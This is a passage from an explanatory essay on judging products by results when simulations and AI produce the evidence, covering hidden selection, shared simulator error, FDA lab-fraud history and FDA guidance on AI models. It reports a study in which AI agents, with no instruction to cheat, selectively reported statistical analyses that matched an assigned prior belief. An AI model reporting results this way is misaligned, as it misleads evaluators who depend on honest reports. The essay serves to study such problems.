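# Judging products by results alone when machines generate the evidence

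## Judging by results, judging by process, and what machines change

Outcome-only evaluation means judging a product by the results submitted for it, without examining how they were produced. A programming contest that accepts any entry with the right outputs works this way, and so does a buyer who compares two batteries by rated capacity. Process-based assurance means deciding whether to trust a product by examining how it or its evidence was produced, including the methods, records, code and controls against error. Drug regulators rely on it when they inspect factories and clinics. Most evaluators combine the two, so the practical question is how far they can trust results without checking the process.

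For most of the history of testing, results were observations. Somebody drove a car, dosed patients or loaded a beam until it broke. Computers now produce much of the evidence that evaluators read. Evidence is machine-generated when a simulation, a data-generating model or an automated analysis produced all or part of it.

A simulation runs equations that describe how something works. For a weather forecast, for example, a computer takes today's readings of pressure, temperature and wind and uses equations from physics to calculate tomorrow's weather. Synthetic data are records, images or answers that a model generates to use in place of observations. A bank might test new software on invented customers whose ages and balances follow the pattern of its real ones. In automated analysis, a program interprets real observations, as when a watch turns a night of wrist movements into a sleep score.

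The term "synthetic data" has no settled meaning. Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*, adopt the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition, which covers both simulation and statistical modelling. They divide synthetic data into process-driven data, which come from equations for a biological or clinical process, and data-driven data, which come from a model trained on actual records. It helps to keep the word "simulation" for the process-driven kind, because the two kinds go wrong differently. Equations can leave out something that matters, while a trained model tends to reproduce the gaps and distortions in its records. Pasculli and colleagues also found medical authors using "synthetic control arm" for the records of real patients from outside a trial, so the label alone doesn't show whether the data were measured or generated.

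### Regulating outputs and regulating management

Scholars of regulation were arguing about results and process well before machines generated the evidence. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. Performance-based regulation applies to the output. It might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the firm decide how to stay under the cap. Technology-based regulation prescribes the equipment or the steps. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards, write a plan to address them and, under many such rules, keep records that an inspector can read.

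Meat is one of their examples. American inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell, a poor way to detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they did when a reading exceeded the limit. The firm chooses the limits, but the department may review its plan and all its records and can still take samples.

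Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based regulation requires a government that can measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. Where that holds, they expect it generally to be more cost-effective than prescribing technology, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. Prescribing technology is workable where outputs are hard to measure but firms are much alike. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ a lot. Even there, they call its benefits only potential, because a firm with little stake in the public goal may plan badly, or plan well and then not act. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the management-based approach to AI, where they think fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic.

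Outcome-only evaluation is closely related to performance-based regulation and, like it, requires that somebody can measure the results. Coglianese and Lazer note in a footnote that a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney, and they count this as assessing the output if the projection is accurate. A simulated crash or an artificial patient could qualify on the same terms. But somebody must have established that the simulation is accurate, and an evaluator who looks only at the results won't know whether anyone has, because that is a fact about how the evidence was produced.

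### What one favourable result is worth

The loss from not having it can be estimated roughly, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose an evaluator believes that 20% of the products of some type are good. A test passes 80% of good products (its power) and 5% of bad ones (its false-positive rate). *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same power and false-positive rate in its opening example.

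The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a favourable result is if the product is good than if it is bad. Here it is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A 20% belief that the product is good is odds of 1 to 4, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 products, 16 of the 20 good ones pass and 4 of the 80 bad ones pass, so 16 of the 20 that pass are good, which is 80%.

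That is a large gain from a single number on a page, and the evaluator got it by knowing something about the test but nothing about the product's design. The ratio of 16 applies only if the test was run once, with these error rates, and the result was reported whatever it showed. If the procedure was different, the same page would be stronger or weaker evidence.

### Hidden selection

Suppose the maker uses hidden selection, running the test 20 times and submitting the best run without saying how many there were. The submitted page looks the same as it would after a single run. A bad product fails all 20 runs with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it now passes 64% of the time. A good product almost always passes. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 16 to about 1.6, and a favourable result raises belief that the product is good from 20% to only about 28%.

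Very little extra information would fix this. If the maker shared all 20 results, a good product would show about 16 passes and a bad one about one, so they would be easy to tell apart. Even knowing only the number of runs would help. An evaluator who knows there were 20 can require the best of them to meet a false-positive rate of 0.25% instead of 5% (a Bonferroni correction), which brings a bad product's overall chance of passing back to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty analyses of one dataset overlap, so their combined false-positive rate would usually be lower than 64%, by an amount that depends on the overlap.

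Expensive evidence is vulnerable too. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had named their main outcome beforehand in a public registry, 2 (8%) did. A before-and-after comparison of 55 trials cannot isolate the effect of registration, partly because other things about heart medicine also changed. It may be more telling that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. Investigators in nearly half the later trials could perhaps have reported a success if they had been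 free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

Those investigators could choose among outcomes within a trial, but hardly anyone can afford to run a large heart trial 20 times and keep the best. Machine-generated evidence removes that limit. A documented example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of two anonymous AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing its Llama 4 models. An unstated policy let a few developers test in private and withhold scores they did not like. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper's leading recommendation is that every score be published permanently on submission.

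The search can also happen inside the analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a research question and a paragraph stating a prior belief, such as a view for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. None was told to cheat. On whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. They still did so after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship from the data.

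Reviewers mostly missed the problem. An AI reviewer, given about as much detail as a published paper contains, found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of the human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. The experts agreed with one another only weakly, so a pass is weak evidence that a report is sound. The problem was much easier to see in the logs. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, diverged as they explored, and diverged further when each chose what to report. An agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so twenty would cost less than $34.

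Other work also finds that choices in design and analysis can change the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a number seen beforehand. Depending on the version, a researcher could report strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same dataset and hypothesis built many defensible analyses that reached meaningfully different conclusions. The paper treats this as a structural opening for selective reporting.

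Vaccaro proposes registering the prompts, models and analysis in advance, together with the history of pilot runs. Miao and colleagues propose a method closer to outcome-only evaluation. Agents make analysis easy for evaluators too, so an evaluator with the raw data can have them run many plausible analyses and see where the submitted one falls among them. The "m-value" is the probability that an analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. When Miao and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study in which human teams had all analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. That is more than chance would give, but it hardly suggests widespread abuse. An evaluator can't use the method when a maker submits only a result, because it requires the raw data.

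### Shared error

A maker can report every run and still mislead unintentionally if the results have a shared error, meaning a fault in the generator that affects all of them. For example, if a driving simulator gives wet roads too much grip, simulating more miles won't correct the error.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a simulator has a fault that gives every product the results a good product would get. Otherwise it works like the test above. A bad product passes a single run with probability 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the likelihood ratio of one pass is 4 instead of 16, and more runs help very little.

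| Runs, all favourable | Ratio if the simulator is certainly sound | Belief | Ratio with a 20% chance of shared error | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 256 | 98.5% | 4.92 | 55.2% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 99.9% | 4.995 | 55.5% |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | towards 100% | 5 | 55.6% |

The ceiling exists because a bad product has at least a 20% chance of getting whatever results a good one would get. No set of results can therefore be more than 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as probable from a good product as from a bad one. Even a million runs could not raise the evaluator's confidence that the product is good above 56%.

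More agreement can lower confidence in a result, not only fail to raise it. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) work through a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of agreeing witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses the probability falls, because real witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement suggests bias. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They apply similar reasoning to the repeated computer tests that cryptographers use to check that a number is prime, and find that some analyses underestimate the error rate by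 a factor of up to 2^80. Close agreement among a simulator's runs is therefore poor evidence that the simulator is right.

The problem is worst when the claimed failure rate is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation of a tiny risk gives the probability of disaster assuming the expert's argument is sound. If the argument is much more likely to be flawed than the disaster is calculated to be, the calculation is suspect. For example, there is little reason to trust a simulated failure rate of one in a million to that precision if there is a one in a hundred chance that the simulation is wrong.

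Evidence that does not come from the simulator can raise the ceiling, and so can a reason to think the simulator is sound. A single physical test with a likelihood ratio of 16, added to simulated runs already at their limit of 5, gives odds of 20 to 1 and a belief of about 95%, which is higher than any amount of further simulation could produce. If inspecting the model and comparing its output with reference measurements (real observations collected independently of the generator) justified cutting the chance of shared error from 20% to 1%, the ceiling on the ratio would rise to 100 and the ceiling on belief to about 96%. Hendricks-Sturrup, Emmott and Nafie (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation*, recommend a similar check. They say researchers who use synthetic health data to look for new hypotheses should repeat the study on real data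 that was not used to build the synthetic set. Correcting an AI model's grades with a sample of human ones uses the same idea.

An evaluator has to get the 20% or the 1% from outside measurements or from knowledge of how the simulator works. The simulator's own results cannot supply the figure, because in this example they look the same whether a good product was tested in a sound simulator or a bad product in a faulty one.

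### Cheap evidence

So far the share of good products among those submitted has been fixed at 20%. In practice it depends on who applies, which depends partly on the price of testing. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) models approval as a game between a regulator and a proponent who knows more about the product. Bates and colleagues build on the same idea. In both models the maker of a useless product submits it when the false-positive rate times the profit from approval exceeds the cost of the test.

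If an approved product brings a profit of $1 billion and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, a useless product's chance of passing is worth $50 million on average. Its maker won't apply if the test costs $100 million, because the expected loss is $50 million, but will apply if the test costs $1 million, because the expected gain is $49 million.

A maker who knew its product was useless would not pay the higher price, so the evaluator learns something about the product before reading any results. At the lower price, the evaluator loses that information, and the share of bad products can rise well above 80%. Tetenov suggests that the supply of bad ideas may be close to unlimited, since anyone could come up with thousands of worthless education reforms. In an example from Bates and colleagues, there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one. With the same approval rates of 80% for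 effective drugs and 5% for ineffective ones, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

Cheap runs also encourage hidden selection. At $1 million a run, the maker of a useless product can try 20 times for $20 million, with a 64% chance of winning the $1 billion prize and an expected gain of about $620 million. At $100 million a run, 20 tries would cost twice the prize. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, gives a general result along these lines. If research costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses tested, a regulator needs no correction for multiple tests. If the costs are all fixed, so that further hypotheses are free, something like the Bonferroni correction is right. Simulated and automated evidence is close to the second case.

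An outcome-only evaluator can respond by making the test stricter. The false-positive rate has to stay below the cost of the test divided by the profit. That limit is 10% for the $100 million test, so the usual 5% already deters, but it is 0.1% for the $1 million test. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the limit at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes a drug's approval.

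Bates and colleagues calculated the expected profit from testing a placebo under simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that Phase III testing costs $50 million. Under a rule that requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 0.06% chance of approval, and testing one loses money on average even if approval would bring in $10 billion. Under a looser rule that requires one success in two trials, the chance is nearly 5%, and testing the same placebo has an expected profit of $444 million. The FDA uses a good deal of discretion and follows neither rule mechanically, so these figures describe incentives and do not estimate how many placebos are approved.

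Machine-generated evidence could meet a 0.1% false-positive standard if the generator is sound. With the same amount of data, and results that follow a bell curve, tightening the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% cuts the power from 80% to about 27%, so most good products would fail. More runs restore the power, and machines can produce them easily. But with a 20% chance of shared error, the false-positive rate cannot fall below a fifth of the rate at which good products pass, so no threshold that passes a useful number of good products would come close to 0.1%.

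Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible version of strictness, in which the regulator ties the permitted profit to the strength of the evidence rather than to whether it clears a pass mark. They measure that strength with an e-value, a non-negative score, such as a likelihood ratio, whose average is at most 1 when the product is useless. If the permitted profit is the cost of testing multiplied by this score, a useless product earns back at most that cost on average, so bluffing does not pay. They prove that contracts under which bluffing never pays are exactly the ones that give a regulator the best worst-case outcome when it knows nothing about how many applicants are bluffing.

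*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that builds up over time, where the maker may stop whenever the record looks good. For a useless product, the chance that the running score ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*. A maker who pays $1 million to enter and hopes for $1 billion would therefore have to bring the score to 1,000. In the running example, each pass multiplies the score by 16 and each failure by about 0.21, so three straight passes would be enough (4,096). A useless product would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, no matter how its maker chose when to stop.

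This guarantee is impressive to get from results alone, because one common form of selection, choosing when to stop, no longer matters and nobody has to watch for it. But it doesn't cover a maker who quietly discards a bad record and starts a new one without paying again. And if a simulator has a 20% chance of shared error, its results can't justify a score above 5.

All of these models also take some facts about process as given. Tetenov's regulator receives the data along with proof that the proponent spent the money, and both sides know how the test behaves for products of each quality. In one limiting case in the 2014 paper, where proponents are certain of their product's quality and can choose how much to spend, the regulator ignores the data and approves anyone who has spent as much as a useless product would earn. The cost of a clinical trial is hard to hide, but it is much less clear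 what would prove how much a proponent spent on a file of simulated results.

The models assume a maker who knows the product is useless, or nearly so, though Tetenov extends the result to some uncertain proponents. Many makers sincerely believe in what they submit, so the models shouldn't be read as describing most applicants. The profit that matters in them is also the profit on a useless product, which may be short-lived if customers soon find out. Still, I think most regulators would agree that the models are right about the direction of the effect, and that when favourable evidence costs less, more applicants come forward with little to offer besides luck.

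### The case for looking only at results

The case for outcome-only evaluation is still strong. It leaves makers free to choose their methods. Coglianese and Lazer note that a rule prescribing a technology can remove a firm's reason to look for a better one. That danger is greater in a field where methods change every few months and an evaluator who had to approve each one would always be behind. Outcome-only evaluation is also easy to administer, because comparing a result with a threshold takes less time and expertise than reading someone's code. Small makers without a compliance department can compete on equal terms.

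The main advantage of judging by results is that it does not reward paperwork. A maker with a poor product can still write an excellent plan. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. Coglianese and Lazer report that the law does not require firms to follow their plans and that the public cannot read them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can bring improvements, but are unlikely to bring ones large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Language models also make plans easier to write, so the argument about evidence that is easy to produce applies to process documents as much as to results.

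The case for judging by results alone is strongest when the evaluator does the measuring. An evaluator who runs a physical test once, on a product the maker cannot swap or retest, doesn't have to worry about hidden selection or trust a simulator. The case weakens as the maker does more of the measuring and does it in its own software. Even then, the missing facts may be few and easy to supply. In the heart trials, for example, the registry entries that accompanied the fall from 57% to 8% named a main outcome in advance but left investigators free to choose the drug, dose and comparison.

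## How drug regulators came to inspect the process, and their rules for AI evidence

In March 1976 the FDA approved naproxen, an arthritis drug. Because people take such drugs for years, the agency wanted a long-term toxicity study in animals. The manufacturer, Syntex, had supplied a 22-month rat study carried out by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a contract laboratory near Chicago. That June, three FDA staff, including a veterinarian named Adrian Gross, visited IBT and read its internal records. According to FDA testimony in the US Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), they found that original records were missing, that it was unclear which rat was which, and that IBT had never reported some tumours to Syntex, so Syntex could not have reported them to the FDA.

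IBT was the largest private testing laboratory in the country. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, put its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all tests done in private American laboratories. Although no computer generated IBT's false results, the FDA had been in the same position as an evaluator of simulated results today, reading a table without having seen what produced it.

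### What the inspectors found

Another suspect study concerned triclocarban, the antibacterial ingredient in most deodorant soaps. An FDA expert panel had relied on IBT's interim reports to estimate that the harmful dose was 500 to 1,000 times the dose people got from washing. Gross could not establish from the records how many rats had been in the study, even after two meetings with IBT. A federal grand jury later indicted four men over the study. It charged that the report described the study as lasting 24 months although many of the animals had been in it for much less time, and that the mortality tables left out a substantial number of deaths. A court in Chicago convicted three of the four in 1983.

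Rosner and Markowitz also quote Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist on IBT's studies of industrial chemicals called PCBs. Smith testified that nobody had recorded the rats' weights for some periods, and that the laboratory's director, Paul Wright, made up numbers to fill the gaps. With the gaps filled, the finished report looked better than an honest one would have.

A careful reader could sometimes spot trouble without visiting the laboratory. Gross noticed from reading IBT's preliminary and final reports on Virazole, an antiviral drug, that they gave different numbers of deaths for the same six months. But this showed only that at least one figure was wrong. For another drug, isoprinosine, Gross compared the report with IBT's internal records and found that the report understated the number of tumours.

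The FDA moved to withdraw its approval of Syntex's naproxen, saying the application contained untrue statements. Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drugs bureau, told the senators that this was not a safety case. Gross said there was no proof that naproxen caused cancer and no proof that it did not. A study that would have looked clean whether or not the drug was safe has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides almost no evidence of safety. Naproxen may have been a good drug, and it is still on sale, but doctors in 1976 were prescribing it without the evidence that the FDA believed existed.

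Published counts of the invalid studies differ. OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier, reports that an FDA audit rejected 618 of 867, or 71%. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) count of 801 invalid tests on 140 chemicals. The auditors covered only a small part of IBT's 22,000 studies and probably concentrated on those that mattered most to regulators, so the 71% may not apply to the rest.

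### Good Laboratory Practice

A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history by RQA, a professional body for research quality. The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in June 1979. The EPA (1983) later set matching standards for tests of pesticides and toxic substances. These standards cover laboratory operations, animal care, test documentation and data handling.

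Most of the FDA's requirements correspond to a problem at IBT that a reader of the final report could not have seen.

| What happened at IBT | What a reader of the report saw | What the FDA's rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lost track of individual rats | The number of animals in each group | A way to identify each animal throughout a long study |
| A manager invented missing weights | A complete set of weights | Prompt entries, signed and dated, with corrections that leave the original readable |
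| Dead rats decomposed before anyone examined them | The number of tumours found | An independent quality assurance unit that inspects the study while it is under way, and an archive of specimens |
| IBT would not list all its studies | One study at a time | A master schedule of every study, open to FDA inspectors |

The master schedule guards against the hidden selection of studies. In 1977 the FDA did not know which products IBT had tested. IBT's lawyers would identify only studies that a client had already submitted to the government, and the FDA told the Senate subcommittee that it had no legal power to demand the rest. The lawyers would therefore not have identified an unfavourable study that a client had withheld. Rosner and Markowitz describe how Monsanto, disappointed by some of the PCB results, arranged for IBT to repeat some of the work "to arrive at better conclusions". With a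 master schedule, an inspector could have seen both the original studies and the repeats.

### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies a similar approach to AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Guidance does not bind companies, which may use another method that satisfies the law. The draft has seven steps and illustrates the first three with hypothetical products.

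Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants to send low-risk participants home. Step 1 is to state the question, in this case which participants are at low risk. Step 2 is to define the model's context of use, meaning the specific question it helps answer and its role in answering it. The company's model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and the company will use that prediction alone to decide who goes home.

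In step 3 the company assesses model risk, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be, however it was reached. For Drug A, the model's output alone determines the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so both ratings are high, and so is the model risk.

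Drug B is an injectable medicine, and its manufacturer wants an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high here too. But staff will also measure the volume directly in a sample from each batch. That makes the model's influence low, and the FDA rates the model risk as medium. If the manufacturer dropped the sampling, the risk would rise without any change to the software. (The FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.)

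In step 4 the company plans how to show that the model is credible in its context of use. The plan should describe the model's design and inputs, where its training data came from, how people labelled them, and how the company tracked software versions. It should also describe the test data, which must be independent of the data used to build the model and could come from a different trial or hospital system. The company carries out the plan in step 5, and in step 6 it writes up the results and any departures from the plan. In step 7 the company or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can rely less on the model by adding other evidence, test the model more rigorously or add data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use.

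A hypothetical calculation for Drug A shows why it matters that the test data are independent of the training data. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and that the company reports a model that catches 90% of such people. If that figure holds for new patients, the model would miss five people, who would go home and fall ill there. But the submitted page would also show 90% if the company had measured it on patients the model had already seen in training. If the true figure for new patients were 60%, the model would miss 20 people.

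The draft is weaker on hidden selection. Companies should say how they used each dataset, but the FDA's list of what to report does not include how many finished models they tried on the test data before choosing one. A reviewer could still ask for that number, since the FDA says the list is not exhaustive.

The guidance was still a draft at the end of June 2026, 17 months after publication, according to the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. A month later, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the 2025 draft, said it was unclear who now led the FDA's AI work. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development. The principles are general and cover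 many of the same topics as the draft, including a clear context of use, checks in proportion to risk, and documentation of data.

### Drug discovery and the limits of the exemption

The FDA's draft guidance excludes AI used only in drug discovery. It doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that a model that suggests a molecule provides no evidence about it. The molecule must still go through laboratory tests and human trials that don't depend on the model, and if the model's suggestions are poor, most of them will fail at the company's expense. Good Laboratory Practice has a similar exemption for exploratory work on whether a substance has any potential use. Judging by results alone suits discovery well because independent tests come afterwards.

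That reasoning fails if AI also supplies the later evidence. The FDA's draft formally covers this case, since its listed uses of AI include reducing the number of animal toxicity studies. But the value of that evidence can depend on what the company did during discovery.

Suppose a toxicity model clears 90% of safe molecules and 10% of toxic ones. If the company chose a molecule without the model's help, a clean prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of safety. But suppose the company used the same model during discovery and discarded every molecule it flagged. Every remaining molecule, toxic or not, would get a clean prediction again, so a second clean prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1. The screening removed many toxic molecules, so the candidates that reach the FDA may be safer on average. But a reviewer who already expects candidates to be fairly safe, and then treats the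 clean prediction as new evidence, counts the same evidence twice.

The error could be larger if discovery software searches millions of molecules for ones that score well on the toxicity model. Such a search may select the molecules that the model wrongly clears. The model's accuracy on independent test data would not reveal this, because the test molecules did not come from the search. Under step 4, the company should explain whether its test data resemble the cases the model will be used on, so a reviewer could ask how the company found the molecule. The exemption for discovery would be safer if the FDA required companies to answer that question whenever the model used in discovery, or one trained on the same data, also supplies safety evidence.

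### Computer models in place of animal tests

The FDA has also been making it easier to replace animal studies with new approach methodologies, which include human cells grown on chips and computer simulations. Its progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes a draft guidance of 18 March 2026 with four principles for validating these methods. The developer should define the method's context of use. The developer should show its human biological relevance, meaning how it can assess toxicity in people. The developer should also characterise it technically, with evidence that it is robust and gives reproducible results. The method should be fit for purpose, meaning that its results help the FDA make a decision. The FDA says the draft does not deal with particular methods or with drug discovery.

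Animal studies are also vulnerable to shared error. The progress report cites TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys tolerated at up to 500 times the dose planned for people. In 2006, all six healthy volunteers who received it had an immune reaction that caused multiple organ failure. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys, so testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger. Animal results are real observations, but they are reference measurements for human safety only to the extent that the animals respond as people do.

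On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies". According to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the rule amends five parts of the regulations and includes computer modelling in its definition of a nonclinical test. The wording follows a law that Congress passed in 2022.

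The rule removes language that could suggest only animal tests are acceptable. The change may be modest, because the FDA was already accepting other evidence. Its staff reviewed 15 years of submitted alternatives to animal testing and found that 49% were computer methods. The FDA also says the rule doesn't prohibit animal studies or change its standards of evidence.

The rule therefore leaves reviewers to judge, case by case, whether a model is good enough for a particular question about a particular drug, and the FDA advises developers to consult the relevant review division first. A method can earn trust by predicting the effects of drugs whose effects on people are already known. Nexithon Technologies reports that a liver chip from the company Emulate, tested on 27 drugs, detected 87% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. With so few drugs in the test, the true rate of false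 alarms could be well above zero. The FDA had not formally qualified the chip by October 2026.

The rule also leaves a gap in process inspection. Part 58 of the regulations, which contains Good Laboratory Practice, is not among the five parts the rule amended. It applies to experiments on a "test system", defined as an animal, plant or microorganism, or part of one. On its face, it does not cover a study done entirely on a computer. A company could therefore submit a simulation as a nonclinical test without the signed entries, master schedule and quality assurance unit required for a rat study. The 2025 draft on AI and the March 2026 draft would supply some of the missing checks, but neither is binding.

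The rule was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. It is a direct final rule, which agencies use when they expect no serious opposition, and the FDA normally withdraws such a rule if it receives a significant objection. At the end of September, the campaign group Species Unite was still urging people to comment in *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update* (2026). The FDA usually allows 75 days for comments, which would run to about 6 December, and confirms the effective date afterwards. In July, the House of Representatives passed the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), a bill that would require the FDA to issue such a rule.

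### A false clinical dataset

IBT's staff invented numbers to fill gaps in real studies. In 2023 the eye surgeons Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that a language model had fabricated an entire clinical dataset. The dataset compared two kinds of corneal transplant in a few hundred invented patients and showed better results for one, although a real trial had found similar results for both.

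The journal *Nature* asked two biostatisticians at the University of Manchester, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the data for signs of fabrication. They found many patients whose recorded sex did not match their first name. Measurements taken before surgery did not correlate with those taken from the same patients afterwards, which would be very odd in real eyes. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Wilkinson and Lu also checked the eye-scan values for suspicious patterns of digits and found none.

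The screening caught the forgery from the submitted data alone, which is a point in favour of judging by results. But Wilkinson and Lu needed a row of data for each patient. Many readers of a published trial see only a table of averages, which contains no names or pairs of measurements to compare. One forged dataset is also weak evidence of how often the screen would miss a forgery or wrongly flag an honest researcher's data, and a forger who knew about these checks could correct the faults. An inspector could instead visit the hospital and ask for the consent forms, operating lists and original scans, which is much closer to what Gross did at IBT.

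### The objection that process rules are only paperwork

Most of the burden of process rules falls on honest firms. A laboratory that would never fabricate data must still sign and date every entry, store specimens for years and pay for a quality assurance unit, which is hardest for small laboratories. A dishonest laboratory can fill in the same forms, and Rosner and Markowitz note that IBT's PCB reports seemed scientifically rigorous. A laboratory could also follow every rule and still run a poor study, for example by testing a chemical on a strain of rat that is insensitive to it.

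The burden is real, but honest firms also suffered when nobody checked. The EPA reported that many products needed lengthy retesting after IBT's data turned out to be false, and in 1983 the makers of 34 pesticides had 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so. Some of IBT's clients knew about the problems, and Rosner and Markowitz cite FDA findings of strong evidence that Monsanto did. But the drug company Sandoz wrote to the FDA about serious faults in a study it had paid for. Honest laboratories had to compete for business with one that could save money by skipping work such as weighing its rats. The FDA's AI draft also limits the burden by matching the work required to the model risk. A company with a low-risk model might have to provide very little, and some companies could keep their report on file for inspectors instead of submitting it.

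Complying only on paper is also harder than it sounds if somebody checks the records. A false table only has to look plausible, but false records have to agree with one another and with things outside the file, such as the number of rats the laboratory bought and the tissue in its archive. IBT's records failed such a check. According to Sandoz's letter, they showed some animals dying more than once and others disappearing and coming back.

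This protection is weaker for machine-generated evidence. A simulated study has no rats or tissue to count, and a language model can cheaply write thousands of consistent log entries. The most useful records will probably be ones the company cannot rewrite afterwards, such as logs that an outside party stores as the runs happen, or test data that the regulator keeps to itself. Someone will also have to read these records, since IBT had been in business for 23 years when Gross and his colleagues opened the files on naproxen.

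## Simulated patients in tests of medical devices

The FDA had to judge simulated evidence about medical devices long before its September 2026 rule on nonclinical tests of drugs. In 2008 it accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials, and ten years later its researchers repeated an entire human trial in a computer simulation to see whether the result would be the same.

### A breast-imaging trial without people

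A mammogram is a flat X-ray in which overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from a range of angles, and a computer combines them into a stack of slices. To win approval for tomosynthesis as a replacement for its own mammograms, Siemens had relied on a human trial that took about four years. Badano, Graff and colleagues replicated that trial in a project named VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation), described in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018).

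The researchers first made 3,000 virtual patients in four grades of breast density. For each one, a program filled a breast-shaped volume with randomly arranged fat, glands, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, and engineering software then flattened it as a mammography machine would. The researchers dropped 14 patients because of computing errors, which left 2,986.

They then put lesions into about two-thirds of these patients. Each lesion was either a spiky mass 5 mm across or a cluster of five tiny specks of calcium, and the program placed it where breast cancers commonly start.

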